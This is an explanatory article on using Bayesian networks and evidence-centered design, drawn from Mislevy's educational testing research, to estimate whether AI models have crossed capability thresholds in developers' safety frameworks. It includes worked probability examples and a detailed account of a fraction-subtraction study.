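# Bayesian networks for assigning AI systems to capability levels from task results

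## Capability levels and inference from task results

A Bayesian network is a graph of variables connected by arrows, in which no path along the arrows returns to its starting point. Each variable has a table of probabilities for its values given the values of its parents (the variables whose arrows point to it). Since the 1990s, researchers in educational testing have used these networks to infer from a student's answers which skills the student has mastered.

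AI safety has a similar problem. Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, publish safety frameworks that call for stronger safeguards at certain capability levels. Evaluators can't observe these levels directly, so they have to infer whether a model has reached one from the tasks it passed and failed. A Bayesian network would let them estimate the probability that it has. The method is established in education, but its use for AI thresholds is still mostly a proposal.

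### What the levels look like in 2026

Evaluators assign a system to a capability level, which is a described degree of ability on an ordered scale. A threshold crossing is the event that a system's true capability is at or above a stated level.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In OpenAI's summary, High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability could open unprecedented new ones. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes bottlenecks that now limit the scale of cyber operations, either by running whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" automatically or by automatically finding and exploiting flaws that are useful in real attacks. It is Critical if, without human intervention, it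 can find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them, or if it can devise and execute novel attacks end to end given only a high-level goal. High models need safeguards before deployment, and Critical models also need them during development.

These definitions date from April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026), but by August it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

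Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, July version) sets two ordered thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A system crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background to create or obtain, and then deploy, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if it can functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to novel weapons. According to footnotes, the scarce experts number perhaps in the hundreds, and the comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The labels CB-1 and CB-2 come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that this model has CB-1 capabilities and falls short of CB-2.

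### Why a pass rate is not enough

A model's pass rate depends on the tasks as much as on the model. Suppose that a model passes 14 of 20 cybersecurity tasks, or 70% (a constructed example). The same model might have scored 95% on twenty easier tasks or 20% on twenty harder ones. A rule that declares a capability threshold crossed when the pass rate exceeds some cutoff could therefore give different results for the same model, depending on which tasks were chosen.

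The definitions also combine several abilities. OpenAI's biological evaluations, for example, cover five stages of creating a threat, from ideation to release. A model that is excellent at two stages and very poor at the other three can have the same average as a model that is mediocre at all five, even though the two would enable someone to do very different things. Similarly, if a model fails a single task that needs three abilities, the failure alone does not show which of the three it lacks.

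A model can also pass a task without having the ability it tests, because it guessed, because the solution was in its training data, or because the scoring script had a bug. It can also fail a task that it is able to do. *ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) points out that some language models respond poorly to certain prompt formats. A low score may therefore reflect the formatting and not the ability. OpenAI treats the result of any one-time attempt to draw out a model's capability as a lower bound, since better tools and prompting may later draw out more.

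### One task and one hidden variable

The Bayesian treatment represents the task result as an observed variable. Evaluators want to know whether the model has crossed the threshold, which is a hidden variable: they don't observe it directly, but it affects what they can observe.

The simplest case has one hidden variable with two values, crossed and not crossed, and one task. The calculation uses three probabilities. The prior is the probability of a crossing before accounting for the task result. The task true-positive rate is the probability that a system with the required ability passes the task. The task false-positive rate is the probability that a system without it passes anyway.

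Here is a constructed case, with a prior of 0.30, a true-positive rate of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.2. Imagine 100 models about which the evaluators know equally little. Thirty have crossed the threshold, and 24 of those pass the task. Seventy have not crossed it, and 14 of those pass as well. That makes 38 passes, of which 24 come from models that have crossed. The probability after the result, the posterior, is therefore

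$$P(\text{crossed}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{0.30\times 0.8}{0.30\times 0.8+0.70\times 0.2}=\frac{0.24}{0.38}\approx 0.63$$

and, if the model fails the task,

$$P(\text{crossed}\mid\text{fail})=\frac{0.30\times 0.2}{0.30\times 0.2+0.70\times 0.8}=\frac{0.06}{0.62}\approx 0.10$$

The same calculation is quicker with odds. The likelihood ratio of a result is its probability if the threshold is crossed divided by its probability if it is not. This is 0.8/0.2 = 4 for a pass and 0.2/0.8 = 1/4 for a fail. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the posterior odds. Prior odds of 3 to 7 become 12 to 7 after a pass, which is a probability of 0.63 as before, and 3 to 28 after a fail.

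Difficulty now has a place in the calculation. The following table, also constructed, keeps the prior at 0.30 and changes only the task.

| Task | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Posterior after a pass | Posterior after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| Easy | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Hard | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.23 |

A pass on the easy task provides almost no evidence about a model's capability level, because nearly every model passes it. A pass on the hard task is nearly conclusive evidence of high capability, while a fail barely counts against the model. A pass rate gives every pass the same weight.

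The prior also affects an evaluation's precision. OpenAI wants evaluations that give "high precision and high recall" indications of a crossing. Recall is the share of real crossings that the evaluation flags, and precision is the share of flags that are right. If evaluators treat a pass on the moderate task as a flag, recall is 0.8 and, with a prior of 0.30, precision is 0.63. With a prior of 0.05, recall is still 0.8, but precision drops to 0.17. Any figure for precision therefore assumes a prior probability of a crossing, whether or not evaluators state it.

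### Several results, and what links them

If the model passes a second moderate task, multiplying the odds by 4 again gives 48 to 7, or a posterior of 0.87. This is valid only if the two results are conditionally independent, meaning that once the hidden variable is known, one result gives no further information about the other.

Task results can be independent given the system's capability level and still be correlated overall. In the constructed example, the probability of passing the second task is 0.38 before any results are in and 0.58 after a pass on the first. This increase comes entirely through the hidden variable. Passing the first task makes it more probable that the system has crossed the threshold, which in turn makes a second pass more probable. But if the second task is a near copy of the first and has the same bug in its scoring script, the results are also correlated for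 a reason unrelated to ability, which is called local dependence. In the extreme case, the second pass adds no information, so the posterior probability of a crossing should stay at 0.63, and multiplying the odds by 4 again would make it far too high.

The psychometrician Robert Mislevy took up this issue at the Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation. His *Probability-Based Inference in Cognitive Diagnosis* (1994) follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl in treating conditional independence as something that people build into their models rather than simply find in nature. For example, when doctors see symptoms that keep occurring together, they may define a syndrome, and this new variable then accounts for the link between the symptoms. In a test, skills account for the links between results on different tasks in the same way.

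### From one hidden variable to a network

A level that requires several abilities needs several hidden variables. These abilities are called sub-skills, and mastery means having one to the required degree. With many sub-skills and tasks, the textbook form of Bayes' rule becomes unmanageable because each additional yes-or-no variable doubles the number of possible combinations of values. A Bayesian network avoids this by recording only the direct connections between variables.

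Mislevy explains the idea with a borrowed medical example. A patient may have flu, a throat infection, both or neither, and may show a fever and a sore throat. The two diseases are independent of each other, and the two symptoms are independent once the diseases are known. The joint probability of all four variables then splits into four small pieces:

$$P(\text{fever},\text{sore},\text{flu},\text{throat})=P(\text{fever}\mid\text{flu},\text{throat})\,P(\text{sore}\mid\text{flu},\text{throat})\,P(\text{flu})\,P(\text{throat})$$

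In the graph, an arrow runs from each disease to each symptom. Each factor in the formula corresponds to one variable and its conditional probability table, which lists the variable's probabilities for each combination of its parents' values. Flu and throat infection each have a prior probability of 0.11. Fever has probability 0.99 with both diseases, 0.90 with either one alone and 0.01 with neither. A sore throat has probability 0.91 with both, 0.90 with throat infection alone, 0.05 with flu alone and 0.01 with neither.

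Applying Bayes' rule to these numbers shows that a second symptom can make flu less likely, which a simple count of symptoms could not show. A fever by itself raises the probability of flu from 0.11 to 0.51. If the patient also has a sore throat, the probability of flu falls to 0.16 and that of a throat infection rises to 0.95. The sore throat is evidence of a throat infection, which is enough to explain the fever, so the fever now provides little evidence of flu.

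When an AI system fails a task that needs two sub-skills, the probability that it lacks each one rises. Later evidence that it lacks one of them lowers the probability that it lacks the other, though not all the way back. The hidden sub-skills and levels make up the proficiency model, which Mislevy also calls the student model. The evidence model gives the probability of each task result, given the sub-skills.

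Two models with the same pass rate can have very different probabilities of being at a given level. In a constructed example, a level requires two sub-skills, each with an independent prior of 0.30, so the prior for the level is 0.09. Five tasks of moderate difficulty test each sub-skill. One model passes all five tasks for the first sub-skill and none for the second. Another passes three for the first and two for the second. Both have a pass rate of 50%, but the posterior probability that both sub-skills are present is about 0.0004 for the first model and 0.06 for the second.

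Mislevy acknowledges that the updating schemes treat the conditional probabilities in the tables as certain, when in practice they usually are not. This is a serious weakness for AI systems, because there is much less past data to estimate these probabilities from.

### Where the method came from

Mislevy turned to networks because cognitive psychologists had begun to describe students in ways that standard test theory often could not accommodate. A child working on balance-beam problems, for instance, may be using one of several increasingly sophisticated strategies, which a position on a single scale describes poorly. He proposed defining a set of simplified student descriptions, stating how probable each answer is under each description, and then using a student's answers to infer how probable each description is. When the answers fit none of the descriptions, the calculation is not useful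 and the researcher has to revise the network. He tried the approach on mixed-number subtraction.

Mislevy asks "Evidence about what?" before any calculation, because a test answer becomes evidence only when someone connects it to a hypothesis. Mislevy and colleagues later made this the basis of evidence-centered design, a procedure for building tests. The designers first decide what claim they want to make about a student, then what behaviour would support it, and then which tasks would bring out that behaviour. In 2015 Russell Almond, Mislevy and three co-authors published a textbook that combines this procedure with Bayesian networks and covers how to estimate and check the models.

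Liu and colleagues applied the design procedure to AI in 2024. They noted that a capability such as language understanding, like a student's reading comprehension, cannot be observed directly. They adapted the five parts of evidence-centered design to benchmarks, the standard task sets on which developers compare models.

| Part in educational testing | Part in ECBD | What the designers have to settle |
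|---|---|---|
| Student model | Capability module | Which abilities the test is meant to measure |
| Task model | Content module | Which items could bring out evidence of them |
| Presentation model | Adaptation module | How to present the items, including prompts and fine-tuning |
| Assembly model | Assembly module | Which items to use, and whether they supply enough evidence |
| Evidence model | Evidence module | How to score each response and combine the scores |

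For each part, designers must describe their choice, justify it and support the justification with evidence. Liu and colleagues applied the scheme to three well-known benchmarks, BoolQ, SuperGLUE and HELM, and found that their creators had left many choices without justification or validation. ECBD guides how designers build and document a benchmark. They can do the combining in its last row with a Bayesian network or a plain average, for example.

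### What developers do now

As of October 2026, no developer or government institute appears to have published a posterior probability from a Bayesian network for one of its capability thresholds. Current practice relies on expert judgment. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, but it also uses "holistic judgment" of all the evidence when it decides that a model has crossed a level. Anthropic admits in its policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that ruling out one of its thresholds for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

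As a result, the verdicts are expressed in words rather than probabilities. OpenAI concluded in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model then in development. That phrase could describe a probability of 0.05 or 0.60. The difference may not matter much to a developer deciding only whether to tighten security at once, but it matters to an outsider who wants to know whether the next round of tests changed the estimate, or whether two companies mean the same thing by the same words.

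Someone would still have to choose the network's sub-skills, prior and tables, but others could see each choice and dispute it. The first obstacle is the wording of the levels. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and their thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Some of these frameworks have since changed, but the definitions above still contain "significantly help" and "reasonably hardened". Until someone decides what would count as an instance of each, Mislevy's question has no answer and there is no hidden variable to compute a probability for.

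## The original procedure in one complete study

Mislevy's question, "Evidence about what?", has a precise answer in mixed-number subtraction, because earlier researchers had worked out which steps each kind of problem needs. Mislevy, Almond and colleagues (2013) built a Bayesian network on that work in *Bayes Nets in Educational Assessment*, a 1999 conference paper that went online in 2013. The paper covers the whole procedure, from choosing the skills to adding new items to an existing test.

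### Five skills and fifteen items

The answers came from Kikumi Tatsuoka's research on how middle-school students subtract mixed numbers. The students typically used one of two methods. In Method A, they convert both numbers to improper fractions, subtract, and reduce the result. In Method B, they subtract the whole numbers and the fractions separately, borrowing one from the whole number when necessary. A problem can be easy with one method and hard with the other, so the 1999 study includes only students who appeared to use Method B, 325 in all.

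An earlier cognitive analysis had laid out Method B as a flowchart. Students got a problem wrong when they couldn't carry out one or more of the procedures it required. Five procedures are enough for any problem that doesn't need a common denominator, and these became the sub-skills of the network:

1. Subtract basic fractions.
2. Simplify or reduce a fraction or mixed number.
3. Separate a whole number from a fraction.
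4. Borrow one from the whole number in a mixed number.
5. Convert a whole number to a fraction.

To solve $7\tfrac{3}{5}-\tfrac{4}{5}$, the student separates the 7 from the fraction (Skill 3), borrows one from it to get $6\tfrac{8}{5}$ because three fifths is less than four fifths (Skill 4), and subtracts the fractions to get $6\tfrac{4}{5}$ (Skill 1). The answer doesn't need reducing, and neither number in the problem is a whole number that must be converted to a fraction.

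The fifteen items fall into six groups according to the skills they require, and each group has its own evidence model.

| Evidence model | Skills required | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1–2 | $\tfrac{6}{7}-\tfrac{4}{7}$ |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 3 | $\tfrac{11}{8}-\tfrac{1}{8}$ |
| 3 | 1, 3 | 4–6 | $3\tfrac{4}{5}-3\tfrac{2}{5}$ |
| 4 | 1, 3, 4 | 7–11 | $7\tfrac{3}{5}-\tfrac{4}{5}$ |
| 5 | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 12–14 | $3-2\tfrac{1}{5}$ |
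| 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 15 | $4\tfrac{4}{12}-2\tfrac{7}{12}$ |

This information forms a Q-matrix, with one row per item and one column per skill. The matrix shows what the test can't measure well. Every item requires Skill 1, and only two require Skill 2. Skill 5 never appears without Skills 1, 3 and 4, so if a student who can't borrow gets $3-2\tfrac{1}{5}$ wrong, the error provides no evidence about whether that student can convert a whole number to a fraction.

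### How the skills depend on each other

The proficiency model gives the probability of each combination of the five skills before a student has answered anything. Preliminary analyses of Tatsuoka's results showed that some of the skills tend to occur together, so Mislevy and colleagues drew arrows between those skills rather than use a simpler model that treats all five as independent. The arrows mostly follow the order in which teachers introduce the skills.

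Skill 1 has no parents, so it needs only one probability. The probability of Skill 2 depends on whether the student has Skill 1. The probability of Skill 5 depends on how many of Skills 1 and 2 the student has.

Because Skill 3 is a prerequisite for Skill 4, the network represents the two with a single variable that has three levels: neither skill, Skill 3 only, or both. Two separate yes-or-no variables would have allowed for students who can borrow from a whole number but can't separate the whole number from the fraction. The probabilities of the three levels depend on how many of Skills 1, 2 and 5 the student has. The level fully determines whether the student has Skill 3 and Skill 4.

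These choices reduce the number of probabilities that the researchers have to estimate. Three yes-or-no skills and one three-level variable have 24 possible combinations, which would need 23 separate probabilities if any variable could depend on any other, but the network needs only 14. The choices also lose some detail, because the table uses only the number of skills a student has. A student with Skills 1 and 2, for example, has the same probability of being able to borrow as a student with Skills 1 and 5.

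The links between skills also let an answer provide evidence about skills the item doesn't require. In 1994, Mislevy compared a network that had these links with one that didn't. Only items that require Skill 3 can change the probability that a student has Skill 3 in the network without them. In the network with them, correct answers on items that require Skills 1 and 2 can also raise that probability, if students who have those skills usually have Skill 3 too.

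He found that leaving out positive links between skills can make the estimates move too little, while leaving out links between results can make them move too much. He considered the second error worse in general. But he also saw a reason to leave out the links between skills. They depend on the order in which students learn, so they may not hold under another curriculum. AI developers would face the same problem if they estimated such links on one family of models and applied them to another that was trained differently.

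### How the answers depend on the skills

Item $j$ has a task true-positive rate, $\pi_{j1}$, and a task false-positive rate, $\pi_{j0}$, which here apply to the whole set of skills that the item requires:

$$P(X_j=\text{correct})=\begin{cases}\pi_{j1} & \text{if the student has all the required skills}\\ \pi_{j0} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This is a conjunctive rule, since strength in one skill can't make up for the lack of another. Items with the same evidence model require the same skills, but each item has its own two rates. Once a student lacks one required skill, lacking more doesn't lower the probability of success. On item 12, a student who lacks only Skill 5 is as likely to succeed as one who lacks all four required skills. Other kinds of probability table avoid this assumption but need more numbers.

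In the 1994 network, students without the required skills had a 0.452 probability of getting $\tfrac{11}{8}-\tfrac{1}{8}$ right. Mislevy noted that such a high rate often occurs when an item has appeared as a textbook example or in homework. The equivalent for an AI model is a task whose solution was in its training data.

### Priors and estimation

For the 1994 network, Mislevy took Tatsuoka's classification of each student as true and counted how often students with and without the required skills answered correctly. In 1999, Mislevy and colleagues instead estimated these rates and the students' skills together.

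They first gave every item the same priors, Beta(21, 6) for the true-positive rate and Beta(6, 21) for the false-positive rate. The Beta distribution is a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability. Its mean is the first number divided by the sum of the two, so the means here are 21/27 ≈ 0.78 and 6/27 ≈ 0.22. Someone who started with every rate equally likely and then saw 20 of 25 students with the required skills answer correctly would end up with Beta(21, 6), so each prior is worth about 25 observations. The researchers described these priors as "just initial guesses" and expected the data to change them substantially.

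The estimation has a circular problem. If the researchers had known which students had which skills, they could have found the rates by counting. If they had known the rates, they could have inferred the skills with Bayes' rule. They knew neither, so they used Markov chain Monte Carlo, which goes back and forth between the two:

1. Start with provisional values for all the probabilities.
2. For each student, draw a set of skills at random, in proportion to how probable each set is given the student's answers and the current probabilities.
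3. Treat these sets of skills as correct, and draw new rates for every item and new probabilities for the proficiency model.
4. Go back to step 2, and repeat many times.

In a constructed example of step 3, suppose 130 students currently count as having the skills for an item, and 105 of them answered it correctly. The new true-positive rate is drawn from Beta(21 + 105, 6 + 25), or Beta(126, 31), which has a mean of 0.80. In another round, 124 or 137 students might count as having the skills. After enough rounds, the draws settle into a stable distribution. Its mean is the estimate, and its standard deviation (SD) shows how uncertain the estimate is.

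The table gives the results for three items, estimated from all 325 students. The likelihood ratios in the last two columns follow from the rates and compare students who have all the required skills with students who don't.

| Item | Skills required | True-positive rate (SD) | False-positive rate (SD) | Likelihood ratio, correct | Likelihood ratio, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1, 3, 4 | 0.81 (0.03) | 0.04 (0.01) | 20 | 0.20 |
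| 12 | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 0.75 (0.04) | 0.18 (0.03) | 4.2 | 0.30 |
| 14 | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 0.68 (0.04) | 0.05 (0.01) | 14 | 0.34 |

Items 12 and 14 require the same four skills, but a correct answer on item 14 provides evidence more than three times as strong as a correct answer on item 12. The difference comes almost entirely from the false-positive rates. A researcher who knew only which skills each item requires would have given the two items equal weight.

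The study also estimated how many observations the data were worth for each rate, excluding the prior. For item 10, the data were worth 108 observations for the true-positive rate and 181 for the false-positive rate. Each student provides evidence about only one of these rates, depending on whether the student has the skills. The two numbers add up to 289 rather than 325 because it is uncertain which students have the skills.

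When most students have the required skills, there is less evidence about the false-positive rate. For one item with a true-positive rate of 0.92, the data were worth 182 observations for that rate but only 37 for the false-positive rate. For dangerous AI capabilities, evidence would tend to be scarcer for the true-positive rate. If no existing model has a sub-skill, there are no data on how often a model with it would pass.

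### Adding the answers one item at a time

Once the researchers have estimated the rates, they can score a new student without assembling the whole network. Each item has a small fragment of the evidence model, which contains the item's result, its two rates and pointers to the skills it requires. The researchers attach this fragment to the proficiency model, a step Mislevy and colleagues call "docking". The researchers then enter the student's answer, update the probabilities of the skills with Bayes' rule and discard the fragment. The updated proficiency model is the starting point for the next item.

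This constructed example uses the estimated rates for items 10 and 14. Suppose that a student certainly has Skills 1 and 3, so only Skills 4 and 5 are in doubt. Item 10 requires Skill 4, and item 14 requires both Skills 4 and 5. The student gets item 10 right and then gets item 14 wrong.

| Skills the student has | At the start | After item 10, correct | After item 14, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither 4 nor 5 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
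| Skill 4 only | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Skill 5 only | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Both | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Total for Skill 4 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Total for Skill 5 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.33 |

The update for item 10 multiplies each starting probability by 0.81 if the row includes Skill 4 and by 0.04 if it doesn't, then divides the results by their sum so that they add up to 1. Item 10 doesn't require Skill 5, but the probability of Skill 5 rises from 0.40 to 0.58 because students with Skill 4 are more likely to have it. The wrong answer on item 14 then counts mainly against Skill 5, since item 10 provided strong evidence of Skill 4.

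After item 10, the next step needs only the four probabilities in that item's column. This works only if the answers are conditionally independent given the skills. If items 10 and 14 had the same scoring error, discarding the fragment for item 10 would also discard information relevant to item 14. Mislevy and colleagues allow several results from a single task to depend on each other but require independence between tasks. They say test designers generally achieve this independence only by studying the domain and constructing the tasks carefully.

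The proficiency model also has to keep the probabilities of combinations of skills. In the example, item 14 depends on whether the student has both Skill 4 and Skill 5, so the separate probabilities of each skill would not be enough to process it. Almond and others had worked out one solution, linking in advance any skills that a single item might require together.

With fragments, students can take different items and still get comparable results. Computerised versions of the Graduate Record Examination, an admissions test for American graduate schools, already worked in a similar way, but with a single hidden proficiency instead of several skills.

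### One student's results

The study illustrates the updating with a student who gave mostly correct answers, except on items that require Skill 2. Mislevy had used the same example in 1994, when he also gave probabilities for combinations of skills.

| Skill or combination | Before the answers | After the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Skill 1 | 0.883 | 0.999 |
| Skill 2 | 0.618 | 0.056 |
| Skill 3 | 0.937 | 0.995 |
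| Skill 4 | 0.406 | 0.702 |
| Skill 5 | 0.355 | 0.561 |
| Skills 1, 3 and 4 | 0.392 | 0.702 |
| Skills 1, 3, 4 and 5 | 0.223 | 0.492 |
| All five | 0.200 | 0.003 |

The student almost certainly has Skill 1, because every item requires it and a student without it would be very unlikely to get most of them right. Skill 3 was already probable, and many items provide evidence for it. The student almost certainly lacks Skill 2, for the same reason that flu became less likely once the patient in the medical example had a sore throat. The student's other answers show that the remaining required skills are probably present, so the best explanation for the errors is that the student lacks Skill 2.

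Skills 4 and 5 stay uncertain partly because they started below 0.5 and partly because the items that require them also require other skills. An error on an item that needs four skills could come from lacking Skill 4, lacking Skill 5 or making a slip. Fewer items require Skill 5, so there is less evidence to separate these explanations. A teacher could use these results to plan a review of Skill 2 straight away, but would need more items before deciding about Skill 5.

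For assigning levels, combinations of skills matter more than separate skills. Multiplying the final probabilities of Skills 1, 3, 4 and 5 gives 0.39, but the network gives a probability of 0.492 for having all four, because Skills 4 and 5 tend to occur together. According to the published figures, the probability of Skill 5 is about 0.70 if the student has Skill 4 and about 0.23 otherwise. Evaluators therefore need the network to calculate the probability of a capability level that requires several sub-skills, since they can't recover it from separate sub-skill scores.

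The table is a fair illustration of how the updating works, but it isn't the output of the network that the researchers had just estimated. The 1999 figures for the five skills are identical to those from 1994, so they appear to come from the older network. The newly estimated probability of Skill 1 in the student population was 0.81, not 0.883. The answers printed in 1999 also include four correct out of five on the items that require Skills 1, 3 and 4, which would put Skill 4 well above 0.702 with the new rates.

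### Calibrating three new items

Testing programmes keep adding items, partly because students share the old ones, which then become easier even though the students are no more skilled. A new item has no rates yet, and re-estimating the whole network for each addition would be slow. Mislevy and colleagues tested a shortcut by treating three of their fifteen items as new.

The researchers first estimated the network from 225 students' answers to twelve of the fifteen items, leaving out three to treat as new. The estimates were very similar to those from the full data, with slightly larger standard deviations. They then used the remaining 100 students' answers to all fifteen items. Answers to the twelve old items showed which skills these students probably had, so the researchers could estimate how students with and without those skills performed on the three new ones.

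The researchers did this in two ways. The full Bayesian version used the earlier estimates and their uncertainty as priors, so the new answers could still change the estimates. The shortcut kept the estimates fixed. Here are the results for two of the new items, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Rate | All 325 students | 100 students, full version | 100 students, shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
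| Item 10, true-positive | 0.81 (0.03) | 0.79 (0.05) | 0.80 (0.05) |
| Item 10, false-positive | 0.04 (0.01) | 0.09 (0.03) | 0.09 (0.03) |
| Item 14, true-positive | 0.68 (0.04) | 0.68 (0.06) | 0.68 (0.06) |
| Item 14, false-positive | 0.05 (0.01) | 0.07 (0.03) | 0.07 (0.03) |

The two versions give almost identical results. The shortcut makes the estimates look slightly too precise because it ignores the uncertainty in earlier estimates. On average, it overstated the value of the data by about 3 observations per rate. The full version valued the data at 14 to 62 observations, so the error was usually small, and the researchers considered it acceptable if the shortcut made the work much simpler.

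This result depends on having good estimates for the old items, which came from the first 225 students' responses. With only ten test-takers at that step, holding those estimates fixed would have hidden far more uncertainty.

The smaller sample had a larger effect than the shortcut. With 100 students, the estimated false-positive rate for item 10 was 0.09 instead of 0.04, which reduced the likelihood ratio of a correct answer from about 20 to about 9. When a false-positive rate is close to zero, a small error in estimating it can greatly change how much evidence a pass provides.

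### What the study had that AI testing may lack

The study had 325 test-takers who were similar enough to share one prior. This assumption, called exchangeability, means that before seeing any answers, the researchers had no reason to expect one student to have different skills from another. But only a few frontier AI models exist at any given time, and they differ in size, training and tools. Running one model 325 times would show how much its own results vary, but not how often other models with the same sub-skills pass a task.

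The researchers also knew much about the domain before they drew the network. They had the flowchart for Method B, Tatsuoka's classroom observations, and her analysis of the same students, and they could select students by method. When Mislevy included both methods in his 1994 network, he had to add a hidden variable for the method each student was using, and each item then had two sets of required skills. An AI model may solve a cybersecurity task by a route that no evaluator has described, and the list of required sub-skills would then be wrong for that model.

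Even with this knowledge, the study didn't compare its estimates with an independent measure of the students' skills, such as interviews. The standard deviations show how uncertain the rates are assuming the five skills and their links are right, so they leave out any uncertainty about the network itself.

Finally, the items suited the skills because each was a short problem with a clear answer, and an analyst could say which procedures it required. Many AI tasks are long, and evaluators would have to work out the required sub-skills after someone else had built the task for another purpose. Mislevy and colleagues said their most important lesson was that different specialists need to work together on the design from the beginning. Once the results of an AI evaluation are in, it is too late to add a task that separates two sub-skills that every existing task requires together.

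## Writing a level as a network of sub-skills and tasks

Designers of a network start from the level's written definition. They have to decide which sub-skills the definition requires, which tasks depend on which sub-skills, and how probable each task result is for each combination of sub-skills. In the fraction-subtraction study, the answers to all three questions came from earlier research, but for an AI capability level, the designers have to work them out.

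### From a definition to sub-skills

OpenAI's definition of High capability in cybersecurity covers two routes: automating whole operations, or automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. A constructed breakdown might use four sub-skills:

1. Finding flaws in software.
2. Writing exploits, which turn a known flaw into a working attack.
3. Moving through a network after breaking into one machine.
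4. Planning a long operation and recovering when a step fails.

Discovery and exploitation need the first two sub-skills, and whole operations need the last three. A security specialist might object that many operations begin with a stolen password and need no exploit. Listing the sub-skills makes such disagreements specific and lets people discuss them before testing, which is better than doing so afterwards.

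Part of the definition is that the automation must remove existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. Whether it does depends on what attackers can already do without the model, so no task result can establish it. The designers therefore have to state in advance what performance they would accept as enough.

Test designers in education also use evidence beyond the wording of a level. *A Bayesian Network Approach to Modeling Learning Progressions* (West, Rutstein and colleagues, 2012) describes how subject experts drafted levels for the Cisco Networking Academy, an international training programme in computer networking. The experts used exam statistics from an earlier curriculum, studies of how novices and experts solve networking problems, and outside research on the skills that different jobs require. For a dangerous capability, the nearest equivalent would be studies of where human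 attackers get stuck.

### One ordered variable

The simplest structure is a single hidden variable whose values are the levels. West and colleagues built one for IP addressing, the system that gives each device on a network its address. Their variable has five levels, from a novice who can follow a script to an expert who can spot a faulty configuration by reading it. Before a student answers anything, each level has a probability of 0.2.

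Two of their test questions are nearly identical. Both are about the same router command, but Question A contains "/24" and Question B contains "/28", which requires the student to subdivide part of an address. Question A therefore separates Level 1 from Level 2, and Question B separates Level 3 from Level 4. The last two columns below follow from Bayes' rule.

| Level | Probability of passing A | Probability of passing B | Posterior, A right and B wrong | Posterior, both right |
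|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.42 |

The probability that a system has crossed a threshold is the sum of the probabilities of the levels at or above it. For Level 4, this is 0.17 in the first case and 0.79 in the second.

This structure assumes that all models acquire the abilities in the same order. A model that writes excellent exploits but can't move through a computer network fits none of the levels. Bayes' rule would probably assign it to a middle level, where the tables wrongly predict middling results on both kinds of task. Researchers who study how students progress have the same trouble with intermediate levels, which they call the "messy middle".

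### A chain of yes-or-no levels

A chain has one yes-or-no variable for each level, with an arrow from each level to the one below. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) builds such a network for assessing whether an AI system could be conscious. Its five levels are levels of description rather than degrees of ability, and they range from a system's behaviour (Level 1) to the interaction between an organism and its environment (Level 5). Capability thresholds could use the same structure.

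Each variable $C_i$ represents whether the system has the organisation that is sufficient for consciousness according to theories at Level $i$. The arrows run from Level 5 to Level 1. Each level has its own observable indicators, which have the same role as task results.

In the strict version, having the organisation at one level guarantees having it at the level below, so $P(C_i\mid C_{i+1})=1$. For example, every system with the organisation at Level 4 also has it at Level 3, but some systems may have it at Level 3 and not at Level 4. Level 3 is therefore at least as probable as Level 4, whatever the evidence. The probability likewise stays the same or rises at each step from Level 5 down to Level 1.

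Chandaria and colleagues considered this too strict. A patient with complete locked-in syndrome is conscious but can't move or speak, and so has the computational organisation of Level 2 without the behaviour of Level 1. In an example with invented indicator values for a fly, the strict links also pushed the probabilities of the coarser levels to 1 although the evidence at those levels was mixed. The general version therefore uses looser links. By default, each level has a probability of 0.8 if the next level in the chain is present and 0.2 if it isn't.

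For capability thresholds, the strict link is usually the right one, because a system at Critical has by definition also crossed the threshold for High. With the default links and no other evidence, the chain would give High a probability of only 0.8 even if the system were certain to be at Critical. The default links also weaken evidence as it passes along the chain. Each link multiplies the effect by 0.6, the difference between 0.8 and 0.2. After four links, the probability of the last level differs by only 0.13 between the case where the first level is known to be present and the case where it is known to be absent.

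A strict link between two levels is safe only if any model that meets the higher level's written definition also meets the lower one's, so designers have to check the definitions. Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons concerns help for people with a basic technical background, and its higher one concerns substituting for scarce experts. A model could conceivably supply what a specialist team lacks and still be of little use to someone with basic training. In that case, a strict link would still count evidence for the higher threshold as evidence for the lower one.

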